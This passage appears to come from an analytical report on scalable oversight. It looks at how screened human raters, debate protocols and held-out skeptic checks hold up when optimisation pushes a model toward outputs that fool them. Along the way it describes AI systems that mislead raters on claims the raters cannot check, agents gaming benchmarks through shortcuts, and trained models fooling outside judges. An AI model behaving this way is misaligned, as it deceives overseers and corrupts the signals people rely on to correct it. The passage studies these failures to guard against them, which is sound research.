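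Screening would succeed completely if the pool approved no bad output that training could reach. Raters could still differ in how they judged good outputs. No test could confirm that a pool is that resistant, so checking the answers is the more practical way to meet this condition. For example, a rater who checks a calculation with a calculator can see that a claimed result is false, however well the model argues for it.

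Telling raters afterwards whether they were right is a weaker remedy. In the last conversation of the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants always faced arguments against a correct answer they felt sure of. The table gives the share who gave up that answer.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | No feedback | Feedback after each conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |
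| Always right | 38% | 67% |

Feedback protected people from an assistant with a bad record, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to errors from a reliable one. After four confirmed successes, two-thirds of participants accepted a false answer in place of a correct one. Raters could face the same risk with a model that is accurate when they can check it and misleading when they can't, because each successful check gives them more reason to trust the answers they can't check.

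Without feedback, participants did not learn from the errors they resisted. In the early conversations they accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones. Yet by the last conversation, those who had used the always-wrong assistant trusted it no less than the others trusted theirs. Raters selected for resisting individual false claims may therefore not become wary of the source.

Raters can also catch errors by knowing things the model does not. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that these people probably did better partly because they answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

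This advantage fades as models improve. If a rater knows the answers to 20% of the questions and the model gets 60% of those right, the rater corrects the other 40% and raises overall accuracy by 8 points. If a better model gets 95% of them right, the rater adds 1 point. Once the model correctly answers every question the rater can answer, the strategy amounts to accepting every answer. A developer could gain more by selecting raters for specialist knowledge, but only until models could answer the specialist questions too.

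Recchia and colleagues found that research can fail to make up for raters' lack of knowledge, and can even mislead them. They hired 106 freelancers to judge 48 hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Their accuracy was 73–74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. After the research they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, since people who found support for any of the model's claims became more willing to believe its conclusion.

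A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing the model's answers and averaged 73% correct. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers. This is only suggestive with so few people, but a developer could instead choose raters who are good at finding answers independently, and have them commit to an answer before reading the model's.

In a simpler experiment with 192 people and an older model, one group read arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model. Reading the arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but did improve it on the questions the model got wrong, a comparison the researchers had not planned in advance. That improvement would be useful to a developer trying to prevent false approvals.

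Automated checks also have gaps. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examines 2,385 records of AI agents working on 15 benchmarks and identifies cases in which agents earned credit through a shortcut rather than the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. In paired comparisons, the shortcuts inflated scores by 0.45 to 1.00. In such cases, the check works as designed but measures something slightly different from what the developer wanted. A complete check would make screening raters less necessary, because the developer could reward correct answers directly.

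### Rare errors on what the trained model writes

Where nobody can check every answer, a developer might settle for a pool of raters that is almost always right. Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier suggested looking for superjudges, proposed a debate protocol in 2025 that makes such an assumption precise. It assumes that people wrongly answer at most a small share ε of the questions in a distribution μ that they might have to judge, although nobody knows which ones.

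In the protocol, a debater called Alice argues that a statement is true and an opponent called Bob tries to refute it. Their debate eventually comes down to simple questions that people answer. Bob also chooses a rule R that marks some questions as unreliable, and he can replace people's answers to those questions with whatever he likes. The only restriction is that

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left(R(x) = 1\right) \le \varepsilon$$

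If Alice wins anyway, her argument doesn't depend on any small group of human judgments. If the debaters are ideal, she can win exactly when such an argument exists.

For example, suppose ε is 1% and Alice's case involves three kinds of judgment, each making up 0.5% of all questions. Bob can overrule any two of them. If her argument needs all three, overruling one defeats her, but if each would establish her conclusion by itself, she still has one left and wins. The protocol therefore favors arguments with several independent supports. It can also be very demanding, because if Bob may choose R after hearing the statement, he can use his whole allowance on the few questions that matter to it.

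Irving distinguishes between choosing μ to be a natural distribution, the questions people normally receive, and an induced distribution, the questions that reach them after the debaters have learned to play well. The choice matters because trained debaters might steer most debates toward strange questions that hardly ever arise naturally. People could then be right on more than 99% of natural questions and wrong on most of the ones they have to answer.

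A screening test has the same weakness, because its prepared arguments are like the natural distribution and the trained model's outputs are an induced one. Suppose the pool misjudges a share ε of outputs like those in the test, and training then moves the distribution of outputs by a divergence D. The share it misjudges afterwards, e, can be as high as the largest value that satisfies

$$e \ln\frac{e}{\varepsilon} + (1-e)\ln\frac{1-e}{1-\varepsilon} \;\le\; D$$

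| Errors on outputs like those in the test | Worst case at D = 1 | Worst case at D = 2 | Divergence at which every output could be an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 82% | 3.0 nats |
| 1% | 36% | 58% | 4.6 nats |
| 0.1% | 22% | 39% | 6.9 nats |

Best-of-n reaches 4.6 nats with about 270 candidates. In the worst case, the 1% of outputs that the pool misjudges are also the ones it scores highest, and a search of that size will select one of them 93% of the time. If the pool's errors are independent of its scores, the error rate will stay at 1% regardless of the number of candidates.

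Screening can reduce ε, but a tenfold reduction, from 1% to 0.1%, adds only 2.3 nats before the guarantee disappears. A developer gets more useful evidence by testing the pool on the trained model's outputs. These are easy to collect, whereas the natural distribution may be hard to define. The pool must judge about 300 outputs without a mistake for the developer to be 95% confident that its error rate on them is below 1%, and about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. Each output needs a reliable verdict from outside the pool, perhaps from a team of experts with much more time. The developer also has to repeat the test as training continues, because the outputs change.

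### Keeping the skeptics out of training

Everything so far assumes that training rewards the skeptics' approval. A developer could instead train on an ordinary pool of raters and ask the skeptics only to judge the results. This works only if the developer hasn't used the skeptics' earlier verdicts to shape the model in any way, including to choose training settings or decide when to stop training.

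The invented example with three kinds of answer shows what the developer would gain. In that example, the broad pool preferred a flattering wrong answer and the screened pool slightly preferred a rigorous-looking one. The table shows how the screened raters' approval changes as training pressure rises, first when they serve only as a check and then when they supply the reward.

| | Before training | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
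|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the broad pool** | | | |
| Correct answers | 33% | 23% | <1% |
| Skeptics' approval | 47% | 35% | 20% |
| **Trained on the skeptics** | | | |
| Correct answers | 33% | 45% | 12% |
| Skeptics' approval | 47% | 61% | 62% |

When the skeptics are used only as a check, their approval falls along with the share of correct answers, and about 45 judgments of each version would usually be enough to detect the full drop. When they supply the reward, their approval keeps rising even as most answers become wrong, so it is misleading as a warning. Training on their judgments still gives better answers at both levels of pressure, so a developer who uses them only as a check gets a useful warning but somewhat worse answers.

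The check works here because the two pools make different mistakes. Khan and colleagues found some encouraging evidence in debate, where more persuasive debaters also made judges more accurate when the judges were different models from the one used to select the arguments. But in the earlier experiment with reasoning judges, the trained model's trick also fooled GPT-4.1, an outside judge. Skeptics are a good check on flattery because they dislike it, but they won't help much against false rigor if they find it as convincing as everyone else does.

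When a model fails, the obvious response is for the developer to change the training and try again. Suppose that 10% of training runs produce a good model, and that skeptics pass 90% of good models and 5% of bad ones. If the developer makes one attempt and releases the model only if it passes, the chance of releasing a bad one is 4.5%. If the developer keeps trying until a model passes, that chance rises to 33%. It rises because repeated attempts amount to a search for a model the skeptics approve, even though the skeptics are no easier to fool than before.

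This assumes that each attempt is independent, but in practice developers learn from failure. If they repeat whatever brought a model closer to passing, bad models will get better at passing too. If the skeptics' pass rate for bad models rises from 5% to 20%, two-thirds of the models that eventually pass will be bad. By then the skeptics' approval has become a training target again, and the developer's decisions have replaced the reward model.

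A developer can limit this by restricting how much the skeptics reveal. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts can lead development along at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different paths. If the model at the end of each path has at most a 1-in-100,000 chance of being bad and passing anyway, the chance that the developer ends up with such a model is at most about 1%. After twenty verdicts there are more than a million paths, and the same calculation gives no guarantee. Written explanations of what the skeptics disliked would weaken the protection much faster, although they are what a developer would most want for fixing the model.

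Recruiting new skeptics for each check would prevent the developer from adapting to the quirks of particular people, but the developer could still adapt to the errors that skeptics share. The check also protects users only if the developer acts on it, and OpenAI did not act on its expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.
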